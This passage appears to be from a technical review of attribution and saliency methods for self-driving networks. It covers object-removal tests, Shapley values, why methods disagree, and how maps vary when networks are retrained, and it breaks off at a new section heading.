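Besides removing the pedestrian, Yang, Huang and colleagues made a darkened version of each image. They lowered the brightness and colour saturation, which reduces a medium grey to about a tenth of full brightness, then added a blue tint and some noise. The detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of the darkened images, so most pedestrians remained visible.

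They then compared two distances between plans, both averaged over the first 2.5 seconds. F is the distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian, and I is the distance between the plans for the original and darkened images. F/I should be far above 1 for a planner that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting. It was between 0.23 and 0.47 for the six driving networks they tested, so the lighting changed every network's plan more than the pedestrian did. The ratio stayed below 1 (0.30 to 0.64) when they used only edits that the detector had confirmed.

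The change in lighting also affected planned speed. In the darkened scenes, the planned speed rose 37% for DiffusionDrive, which relies on a front camera and the car's own motion. It fell 8% for DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six that also uses lidar.

This doesn't invalidate the removal effect. Darkening alters every pixel, while removing a pedestrian alters a small region, and a careful human might also drive differently at night. For a small edit, the patches on empty road give a better noise floor, and the pedestrian's effect is well above it. The more serious problem is that a removal result from a bright image may not apply to the same scene at dusk. Testing this requires a fourth image, darkened and without the pedestrian, which Yang, Huang and colleagues did not make. If removing the pedestrian moved the plan by 0.6 metres in daylight and by 0.1 metres in the dark, the two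 scenes would need different reference rankings.

The direction of the change matters too. Yang, Huang and colleagues looked at cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of the pedestrian's position. They counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. Of 121 cases they report in which the plan moved, clearance grew in 43 and shrank in 42.

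No car carried out these plans, which were made for recorded images. Still, a faithful saliency map should highlight the pedestrian whether the plan moves towards or away from them, so the highlighting is not evidence that the car will avoid them.

### When either cause is enough

Suppose a car brakes if the light is red or if a stopped car blocks the lane. Let r be 1 if the light is red and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the stopped car is there. The braking output is

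$$b=\max(r,c)$$

When both are present, removing either one leaves b at 1, so a removal test gives each a score of zero. The test would miss the two approaching cars for the same reason, since either car alone makes Autoware wait.

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which they could appear. If the light comes first, it raises b from 0 to 1, and if it comes second, it adds nothing:

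$$\phi_r=\tfrac12\big[\max(1,0)-\max(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\max(1,1)-\max(0,1)\big]=\tfrac12$$

The stopped car also gets one half. Adding each cause alone to an empty road, as Lusvarghi and colleagues did with Autoware, gives each a score of 1. The differences persist when the causes are unequal. If the light calls for braking at 1.0 and the car for braking at 0.9, the scores are:

| | Red light | Stopped car |
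|---|---|---|
| Removing it | 0.10 | 0 |
| Adding it to an empty road | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A map that marks the light and the car about equally matches the last two rows well and the first badly. Such cases are common in traffic because many junctions have several signals that show the same colour. Removing one of two red lights from an image leaves the other in place, so the average effect of 0.48 metres that Panda and colleagues measured for traffic lights may be too low.

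Some attribution methods look for a part of the image that is enough to preserve the output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows how, when an image contains several objects of the same kind, their maps can differ from those of methods that measure influence. In the braking example, a map with either the red light alone or the stopped car alone would be correct if the standard is preserving the output.

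Shapley values also have a weakness here, because they split the credit among the causes, and each share shrinks as the number of causes grows. If any one of five objects could bring a car from 8 m/s to a stop, each gets 1.6 m/s. That is below the 2.0 m/s noise floor that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used for PlanT 2.0's speed, so all five would count as irrelevant.

Removing objects in pairs is a remedy that needs less computation than exact Shapley values. For a scene with 15 objects, there are 105 pairs to test, whereas the Shapley values require 32,768 combinations. Removing pairs would identify the red light and the stopped car as causes, but it would miss three causes if any one of them were enough on its own. In a camera image, both methods leave a painted patch in place of every removed object. They also create odd scenes, such as a busy junction at rush hour with only one car.

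### Shapley values for predicted paths

Researchers have applied Shapley values to networks that predict the paths of other road users. These networks take recorded positions as input, so researchers can remove a vehicle without painting over it in an image.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested networks that predict a road user's path from a graph of the scene, in which each neighbour has a link to that road user. They removed a neighbour by cutting its link. As a control, they added a random neighbour from another time or scene, which should not help the prediction. On nuScenes, the networks relied on the road user's own past path, and even the most useful real neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as the random one.

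The method can detect interaction when a network uses it. On recordings of basketball games, real players contributed much more than random ones, and removing all the other players and the ball raised the average error of one network, Trajectron++, by 36%. Makansi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced players with random ones from other games instead of removing them, so the choice of replacement mattered little here, unlike in the MRI study.

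Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found a different pattern in newer networks, where some neighbours improve the prediction and many make it worse, so their contributions largely cancel. For QEANet on nuScenes, the best of five predicted paths was on average 1.20 metres from the true path with all neighbours present, 1.32 metres with none, and 1.11 metres with only the helpful ones. The last figure is optimistic because Jost and colleagues used the true path to decide which neighbours were helpful in each scene.

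They also reran the same trained QEANet with five seeds. Most neighbours consistently helped or consistently hurt in nearly every run, although retrained copies of the network agreed far less. Object scores can therefore be more stable than Alpamayo's even with random sampling. The comparison favours QEANet, though, because whether a neighbour helps is easier to reproduce than its exact rank among 15 objects.

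Neither study provides a ready-made reference for saliency maps, because both measure how inputs affect the prediction's accuracy, not the prediction itself. A parked van might shift a predicted path from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it. The error is the same with and without the van, so the van is assigned no importance, even though it moved the prediction by two metres. To check a saliency map for a planned path, an engineer would have to recompute the Shapley values with a coordinate of the path as the payoff.

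## Why do attribution methods disagree about the same decision?

The red light in the last example scored 0.10, 0.55 or 1.00, depending on whether the experimenter removed it, computed its Shapley value or added it to an empty road. Attribution methods conflict in the same way. If an engineer runs two of them on the same braking decision, one map may mark the car ahead and the other the traffic light.

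### Six measures of disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods can't be compared directly. They instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

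Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Let T_a and T_b be the k highest-scoring features of two maps, ignoring signs. Feature agreement is their overlap:

$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both maps, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same rank and sign. The remaining two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare whole orderings. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that have the same order in both maps.

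Here are two invented maps of one braking decision, where a positive score means that the object makes the car brake harder:

| Object | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Traffic light | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| Pedestrian | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Cyclist | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| Parked van | +0.05 | +0.05 |

With k = 3, the maps share the car and the light, so feature agreement is 67%. The light has a different rank and the opposite sign in map B, so the three stricter measures are all 33%. Pairwise rank agreement is 80%, and the rank correlation is 0.7. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same two maps look similar or different, depending on which one is reported. The 67% feature agreement is also only slightly above chance, since two random selections of three objects out of five overlap by 60% on average.

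### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables of personal data, news articles and photographs. One table described criminal defendants by seven features, and they compared the five that each method ranked highest. Two random selections of five out of seven overlap by 71% on average, so feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, would be high by chance alone. Even so, some pairs consistently disagreed, such as the gradient and integrated gradients, while others consistently agreed, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank.

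The photographs produced the most extreme results. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about the same as unrelated noise. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of an image, reached 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the units, which may be true, but their comparison changes the methods along with the units. LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods. Both blank out random sets of segments and fit a linear model to the results, and they differ mainly in how they weight the samples. Adding up the integrated-gradients and SmoothGrad scores within the same segments would have separated the effect of unit size from the effect of method.

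In driving, Safaei and colleagues found little agreement between their two attribution methods on which image pairs had very different steering maps. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues found that even the ranking of methods changes from one driving network to another.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition means choosing the more plausible map, which for the network that steers by the kerb would be the one that marks the lane line.

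Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is 12 of these 14 people.

### One braking decision, three correct scores

Suppose a network's braking depends only on x, the strength of the signal from the car ahead, and cannot exceed full braking:

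$$b(x)=\min(1,x)$$

The car ahead is close, so x = 2. This is Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable example in another form, where the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1. From a baseline of 1, the whole path lies on the flat part of b, so the score is 0:

$$(2-1)\int_0^1 b'(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha=0$$

| Method | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | How much braking changes if the signal gets slightly stronger or weaker |
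| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | How much harder the car brakes than it would with no signal at all |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 | How much harder it brakes than it would with the weakest signal that calls for full braking |

All three scores are correct. An engineer needs the second score to find out whether the network is braking because of the car ahead, and the first to find out whether it would brake less if that car were half a metre further away.

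With several inputs, the baseline also determines each input's share of the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). In driving terms, x₁ might be 1 if there is a pedestrian at the kerb and x₂ might be 1 if the pedestrian is stepping into the road, and the car brakes only if both are 1. With an empty road, (0, 0), as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a pedestrian standing still at the kerb, (1, 0), as the baseline, it gives all the credit to the pedestrian's movement and none to the pedestrian's presence.

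### Do baselines explain most of the disagreement?

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things. They generated data from known formulas, trained small networks on it, and compared each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. When they centred numerical features on zero, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and methods based on Shapley values all correlated strongly with the true effects. The gradient and SmoothGrad did not, because they measure sensitivity rather than contribution. In another experiment, the task was to find the 10 features out of 20 that mattered, and the gradient did this almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

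Methods can correlate this well and still rank the features of a single scene differently. Suppose a network's braking output is 0.3u + 0.2v, where u is the signal from the car ahead and v is the signal from a pedestrian. In a scene with u = 2 and v = 1, a baseline of zero gives the car a score of 0.6 and the pedestrian 0.2. If the baseline is an average scene with u = 2 and v = 0, the car scores 0 and the pedestrian 0.2, so the pedestrian ranks first. Yet across many scenes, the car's scores under the two baselines differ only by a constant and correlate perfectly. Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores across cases, whereas Krishna and colleagues compared rankings within each case, so their results are compatible.

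However, Koenen and Wright's test data favour their conclusion because, as they acknowledge, the data contain no interactions between features. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, which means the scores add up to the change from the baseline. Both are also linear, so if the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term. For such a sum, these two properties fix every score once the baseline is chosen, so complete and linear methods that share a baseline have to agree.

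Road scenes do contain interactions. In the earlier example, a red light called for slightly harder braking than a stopped car, and their Shapley values relative to an empty road were 0.55 and 0.45. Integrated gradients gives 1 and 0 for the same output, units and baseline. Its straight path fades the light and the car in together, and because the light always calls for slightly harder braking along that path, only the light ever has a nonzero gradient.

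Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy can account for this case because the baseline is only one of the five choices it lists. The others are what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from the baseline to the input, how the method perturbs the input, and the rule it uses to pass relevance back through the layers. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

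Their principle helps prevent engineers from overinterpreting a conflict, but it goes too far. In the braking example, the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 1. Together, the two scores show that the network depends on the car ahead and has already reached its braking limit, which neither score shows alone. A conflict between methods can be informative because they measure different things, provided the engineer knows what each one measures.

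Choices within a single method can matter just as much. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, applied occlusion to a network that maps floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the occluded patches and how they filled them. Filling patches with the darkest value in the image made dry land look most important. Filling them with the average value of dry land made water count for the prediction in some scenes and against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within each patch highlighted the shoreline. The darkest value is a poor way to represent missing content because water also looks dark on radar. A grey rectangle causes the same problem if a driving network mistakes it for a lorry.

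### What the impossibility theorem adds

Koenen and Wright, like Sarpong and Commey, hold that a score is meaningful once the engineer states how it was defined. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even a fully specified score can be useless for predicting how the output would respond if a feature changed somewhat, though people often use scores for this purpose.

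Consider three networks that don't brake at all when x = 0 and brake at half strength when x = 2:

- The first levels off at half strength, so its slope at x = 2 is 0.
- The second brakes steadily harder as the signal grows, with a slope of 0.25.
- The third reaches full braking at x = 1 and then eases off, with a slope of −0.5.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all three networks a score of 0.5, so an engineer can't tell from the score whether a closer car would make the network brake harder, less hard or the same. Like the third network, PlanT 2.0 stopped slowing down for a vehicle that pulled out very close ahead.

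The theorem generalises this example. An engineer wants to decide between two hypotheses about a network's behaviour near the current input, for instance that its braking ignores small changes in the signal or that it responds to them in some particular way. The engineer may use any decision rule, as long as it relies only on the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects it. Both are worst cases over all networks that fit the respective hypothesis. For every complete and linear method,

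$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with one half for each, already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes first that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the engineer is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple two-piece linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this when the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear. The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the input, then changes how each behaves further away until both get the same score.

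Because of these assumptions, the theorem doesn't cover some uses of attribution. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer the sensitivity question for small enough changes. It also doesn't rule out using integrated gradients, with an empty lane as the baseline, to ask what would happen if the car ahead were absent, because removing the car changes the input all the way to the baseline. Interactions can still make the answer wrong, as when integrated gradients gave the red light a score of 1 although removing it would reduce braking by only 0.1.

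A worst case over all possible networks may not be typical of the networks that training produces. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a simple family of random curves, the sign of a complete and linear score contradicts the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the response. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images.

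The image result is less relevant to driving than the theorem because its features were single pixels of digits, clothes and small photographs. Scoring a whole object, such as a lorry, is more useful than scoring one of its pixels, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some support for this approach. It proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups, so grouping alone doesn't escape it.

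Differences in definition explain why methods disagree, and the theorem shows that settling on one definition doesn't make its scores suitable for every purpose. Many questions in driving are about nearby changes, such as a car a few metres further back or a pedestrian half a step closer. For these, Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the question and then run the network on the changed inputs is better than choosing among maps. In their ten-pixel example, detecting an effect with 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs. But with a planner like PlanT, an engineer can test one car in 20 positions with 20 runs.

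### Why agreement is not proof

In the examples that the theorem's proof constructs, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to cite the theorem as showing that disagreement is unavoidable. An engineer could run integrated gradients and SHAP on such a network, find that they agree perfectly, and still know nothing about how the network responds to a small change.

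Some methods agree because they compute the same thing. In ReLU networks without bias terms, for instance, the basic form of LRP gives exactly the same result as gradient times input, so their agreement should not count as independent evidence.

Other methods agree because they share an error. Schlegel and Hänsch found that three of their ways of replacing an image patch gave similar maps: using the average value of dry land, a value sampled from the surroundings, or a patch from another image. Dry land dominates the data, so all three mostly replaced the patch with something like dry land. In several groups of scenes, these maps ranked land above water. But when Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions in that order, the flood prediction persisted until they reached the water. They conclude that the maps had missed what drives the prediction.

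That test has its own weakness because the deletion score, as its formula is written, includes the deleted pixels, while the maps measure only a patch's effect on the rest of the flooded area. Deleting water therefore has a direct effect on the score that the maps aren't meant to capture. Still, the three replacements agree because their content is similar, so their agreement adds little evidence that the maps are right. Replacements could agree for the same reason in a driving test if an engineer covered a car in turn with average road colour, nearby asphalt and a random patch from another street.

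*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. If developers train for agreement, then agreement on the finished model shows that the training worked, and a separate test is needed to check whether the maps are faithful.

### When two maps of one braking decision conflict

Suppose a planner slows to 3 m/s at a junction. Integrated gradients marks the car ahead, and the plain gradient marks the traffic light. Sarpong and Commey suggest a protocol for such conflicts, which the following steps adapt to driving:

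1. **Match the output and the units.** Both maps should explain the planned speed at the same moment. The engineer should add up the scores within the same object outlines and treat signs, clipping and smoothing in the same way, because these display settings alone can make two heat maps look different.
2. **Compare the definitions.** Here the gradient concerns small changes, and integrated gradients concerns the difference from a baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the engineer should repeat the calculation with a more meaningful one, such as the same junction with an empty lane.
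3. **Check the numerical error.** Integrated gradients should add up to the difference between the two outputs, so any gap reveals an error directly. Methods that use random samples need more samples and a second seed.
4. **Run the network on altered scenes.** The engineer removes the car, moves it back slightly and changes the light, then compares each effect with the noise floor.

If the first three checks find no explanation, the protocol ends by reporting a real disagreement. The fourth step, which follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, is worth taking in any case. Suppose the noise floor is 0.2 m/s, and the planned speed rises to 8 m/s when the car is removed, to 3.1 m/s when it is moved back by two metres, and to 3.6 m/s when the light is turned green. The car is then the main reason for the low speed, but its exact position hardly matters, which would explain why the gradient map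 barely highlights the car. The light has a smaller, separate effect. Averaging the two maps would have hidden this, just as averaging the scores of 0 and 1 in the earlier example gives 0.5, which measures no quantity of interest.

The engineer should write down the question before looking at either map. Otherwise, the engineer may easily keep the map that looks right, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did.

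## Does the explanation survive retraining the network?

The same attribution method may produce different maps after engineers retrain the network from a different random start. The retrained network is usually about as accurate, but it may rely on different cues, because training rewards only correct outputs and several cues can lead to the same correct output. Researchers use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models solve a task equally well in different ways.

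### Two networks in one lane

Suppose every lane in the training data is 3.5 metres wide. Let a be the car's distance from the left lane line and b its distance from the right one, so that a + b = 3.5. Two networks steer the car back to the middle, with positive values meaning left:

$$f_1=k\,(a-1.75),\qquad f_2=k\,(1.75-b)$$

Replacing b by 3.5 − a turns the second formula into the first, so the two networks give the same output for every training image. But f₁ uses only the left line and f₂ only the right one, so faithful maps of the two should differ. Where a lane widens to 4.5 metres, the first network stays 1.75 metres from the left line and the second 1.75 metres from the right line, so they drive a metre apart.

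If the saliency maps of two networks differ, the networks may use different cues, the attribution method may be unstable, or the maps may come from different images. An engineer can rule out the last cause by giving both networks the same recorded frames. In a road test, the images would differ because networks that steer slightly differently soon see different views of the road.

Running the method twice on the same network measures how much its maps vary without retraining. When Safaei and colleagues restarted their search on an unchanged steering network, the maps correlated at only 0.82 on average. With that method, a correlation of 0.8 between maps from two networks would be no evidence that the networks differ.

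Masking each line then shows whether the difference is real. These are invented changes in steering, with a noise floor of 0.3 degrees:

| | Left line masked | Right line masked |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 4.1° | 0.2° |
| Second network | 0.1° | 3.9° |

Here the networks use different lines. If masking either line had changed both networks' steering by about 2 degrees, each network would be using both lines, and the attribution method would be at fault. The engineer should also mask the two lines together, because a network that can steer by either line alone may not change its steering when only one is masked.

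### How much do explanations vary?

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three tables of measurements (dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger networks on news articles. Networks trained on the same data differed only in their starting weights. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, which excluded about half of the radar networks and almost none of the others. The remaining networks had nearly indistinguishable outputs.

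They then compared explanations from five attribution methods, using only inputs for which both networks gave the same answer. The top-ranked features differed widely between networks in nearly all cases. But on the simpler tables, the gradient methods' scores were numerically close, so how unstable the explanations look depends partly on the measure.

Müller and colleagues also checked how many samples or integration steps each method needs before its scores settle. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many as others. A number that is enough for one network may therefore be too low for its retrained copy, and the engineer could mistake the resulting noise for a change in the cues the network uses.

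Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, come closest to separating the sources of variation. Most of their experiments use tabular data, including a table of breast tumours with 30 features, which makes 435 pairs. They ranked the features by their average SHAP score over all test cases and called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons between models:

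| Models | What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 XGBoost models (sequences of small decision trees) | Seed only, with fixed training and test data | 23% |
| 50 XGBoost models | Seed and the split into training and test data | 37% |
| One neural network | Background cases that SHAP uses as its reference, 50 per run | 11% |
| One neural network | Background cases, 200 per run | 4% |
| 20 neural networks | The trained network | 87% |

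Caraker and colleagues attribute the gap between 23% and 37% to the test data, but the training data changed too, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The last three rows give clearer evidence that noise in the attribution method explains only a small part of the neural networks' instability.

The order of two features can flip without a large change in what the model uses. The perimeter and area of the largest cells swapped places in 48% of the comparisons, but their average scores were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.90. A shift from a 51/49 split of the credit to 49/51 counts as a flip, as does the complete switch between the two lane networks. Features with almost no importance can also swap places without consequence.

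### Can one ranking fit every network?

Caraker and colleagues prove that, when features are correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair in order, with no ties. (This differs from the completeness of integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a total.)

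The proof assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce two models in which their order of importance is reversed. For the two lane networks, a complete ranking must put one of the lines first. If the ranking is also stable, the same order applies to both networks and is wrong for one of them. Ranking the lines separately for each network would make the ranking unstable, and declaring a tie would leave it incomplete.

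Stability across retraining is an odd requirement for a saliency map, because a method whose map stays the same whatever the weights would rightly fail the model-randomisation test. The requirement makes more sense when researchers want to learn about the data, for example which measurements help to recognise a tumour. Caraker and colleagues likewise distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn.

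The assumption therefore matters more than the proof. Caraker and colleagues support it with a symmetry argument, which also works for steering. Suppose engineers add a mirrored copy of every training image, with the steering reversed. Let x̄ be the mirror image of x, and let f be a network that uses the left line. Then

$$f'(x)=-f(\bar x)$$

uses the right line. Its error on each image has the same size as f's error on the mirrored copy, so the two networks have the same total error on the training set. Apart from small effects at the image borders, a convolutional network can implement f′ by mirroring its filters. Random starting weights favour neither side, so training is as likely to produce one as the other. But training may also produce a network that uses both lines equally, in which case f and f′ have much the same map.

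### Does the type of model matter more than the seed?

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, argues that explanations depend mainly on the hypothesis class, meaning the type of function a model can represent. The study covers 24 tabular datasets and 93,510 comparisons, each between two tree-based models or between a tree-based and a linear model, using only cases for which all the models gave the same answer. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP scores had a rank correlation below 0.5. A further experiment added neural networks:

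| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Neural network and tree-based model | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear model | 0.51 | 46.9% |

The row for two neural networks is the relevant one for driving, and it doesn't support the title very well. On average, two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a neural network agreed with a different type of model.

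Thackshanaramana claims that the seed hardly matters, mainly because XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had explanations that correlated at exactly 1.000 on every dataset. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produces identical models whatever the seed unless it samples rows or columns at random, so the experiment probably compared each model with a copy of itself.

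Thackshanaramana also argues that, with enough data, tree-based models that make the same predictions will have the same explanations. The lane example shows why this can fail when features are correlated. The two formulas give the same output on any number of images of 3.5-metre lanes, but a version of SHAP that breaks the correlation between a and b gives all the credit to a different line for each formula. Only images of wider or narrower lanes would force the networks to match.

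### Image networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with the random initialization. Retraining could qualitatively change the maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, though some methods were affected more than others.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of the two it belonged to. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the explanations is

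$$C=1-2\,|M-0.5|$$

averaged over all pairs. Indistinguishable explanations give M = 0.5 and C = 1. For four digit networks that differed only in their seed, M was about 0.976, so C was about 5%. The average over all the neural networks was about 33%, compared with 94% for support vector machines, whose training has a single best solution.

The 33% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because C measures how easily a classifier can tell the explanations apart, not how much they differ. If one network always gave a corner pixel a score of 0.001 and the other always gave it 0, the classifier would be right every time and C would be 0. Watson and colleagues also measured M on the explanations they had used to train the classifier, so the classifier could gain accuracy by memorising them.

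*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports a more reassuring result for networks trained on images with a digit in one half and a square patch in the other, where only the digit determines the label. Random initialisation had little influence on the trained networks' gradients. This is compatible with the other findings, since the patch carries no information about the label and a different seed can't lead the network to rely on it instead.

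Coarser summaries can be more stable than single maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), the OSCAR method divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their average score, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then compares the rankings from three networks. In one experiment, the first network had learned hair colour from photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women, the second had learned to recognise gender, and the third had learned hair colour from more balanced data. The first two networks' rankings correlated at up to 0.97 after the researchers removed what both shared with the third, which suggests that the first network used gender as a shortcut. The correlation changed little when they retrained all three networks with other seeds.

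This stability applies to a correlation over a whole dataset, and individual maps may still change. Achara and colleagues also started every network from pretrained weights, which leaves less room for variation than a random start. Their method needs aligned images, such as cropped faces. On a straight road it might distinguish a network that uses the left line from one that uses the right, but pedestrians and traffic lights appear in different places from frame to frame. For these, an engineer could average the scores by type of object instead of by region.

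In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. Across four seeds, the networks agreed on the most important customer about half the time, and on the most important group of constraints, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, 63% to 99% of the time. But chance agreement is much more likely with four groups than with 50 customers. The networks also build routes step by step, so if each continued from its own earlier choices, some of the disagreement comes from comparing different situations, as it would if two cars were compared on a road test.

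### Are driving networks affected?

Nobody appears to have compared saliency maps from driving networks that differ only in their random seed. The nearest evidence comes from path prediction, where Jost and colleagues found that the road users identified as helping the prediction varied far more between retrained copies of a network than between repeated runs of one network.

Researchers have also compared maps of steering networks after larger changes. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) trained Nvidia's steering design with three amounts of artificially altered images. The maps highlighted lane markings after light alteration, more of them but with more noise after moderate alteration, and almost nothing after heavy alteration. The heavily altered data also made the network steer badly, so the maps don't come from equally accurate networks. *Enhancing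 Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) shows that the maps of an ordinary network sometimes highlight only one side of the road, while those of a version with added attention modules highlight more of the centre and the other side. If those maps are faithful, one-sided steering like that of the lane networks occurs here too. However, this comparison changes the network's design as well as its weights.

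The problem is likely to arise on roads because lane lines, kerbs, guard rails and verges run parallel for long distances, and any of them can guide the steering. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) includes a map that highlights the boundary between grass and pavement. Cues for speed are also correlated, such as a red light and the brake lights of the cars waiting at it.

Correlation alone doesn't make feature rankings unstable. In the tumour data, two features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped places in only 2% of comparisons. In data on 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs but no instability, because one feature in each pair was clearly more useful. Scimeca and colleagues found that image networks relied on colour rather than shape from nearly every random start. Retrained steering networks would therefore probably all rely on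 a bright lane line more than a faint kerb. Which of two equally clear lane lines they rely on is more likely to depend on the random seed.

### Averaging the maps

One remedy is to train several networks and average their explanations. Woerl and colleagues report that this removes the noise from saliency maps. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP scores over several models. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and in 3.7% of comparisons between averages of 25 models.

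Closely matched features need many more models. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. To get the order right 95% of the time, the average needs about

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the perimeter and area of the largest cells, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. Caraker and colleagues report that the flips had disappeared at M = 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they were probably comparing the full set with itself. At M = 25, the order still flipped in 30% of comparisons.

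Even a perfectly stable average may describe none of the networks. The average map of the two lane networks gives each line half the credit, but masking the left line disables the first network and leaves the second unaffected. With integrated gradients, a shared baseline and signed scores, the average map is exactly the map of a combined network:

$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}=\frac{k\,(a-b)}{2}$$

This combined network uses both lines and stays in the middle of a 4.5-metre lane, which neither original network does. The average map is therefore correct for a car that averages both outputs but wrong for a car that runs only one of the networks. Caraker and colleagues advise engineers debugging a deployed model to report that model's own scores, with a warning that the scores are unstable.

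The spread between networks is often more informative than the average. If the left line receives half the credit on average across 20 networks, each network may use both lines equally, or ten may use only the left line and ten only the right. The standard deviation of the left line's share is zero in the first case and 50 percentage points in the second.

SmoothGrad averages one network's saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, which takes less compute than averaging over retrained networks. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that stronger smoothing makes the maps less sensitive to the randomness of training, but also less like the network's gradient. It notes that this sensitivity is useful in debugging, when an engineer wants to know why one particular network made a mistake.

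### After a software update

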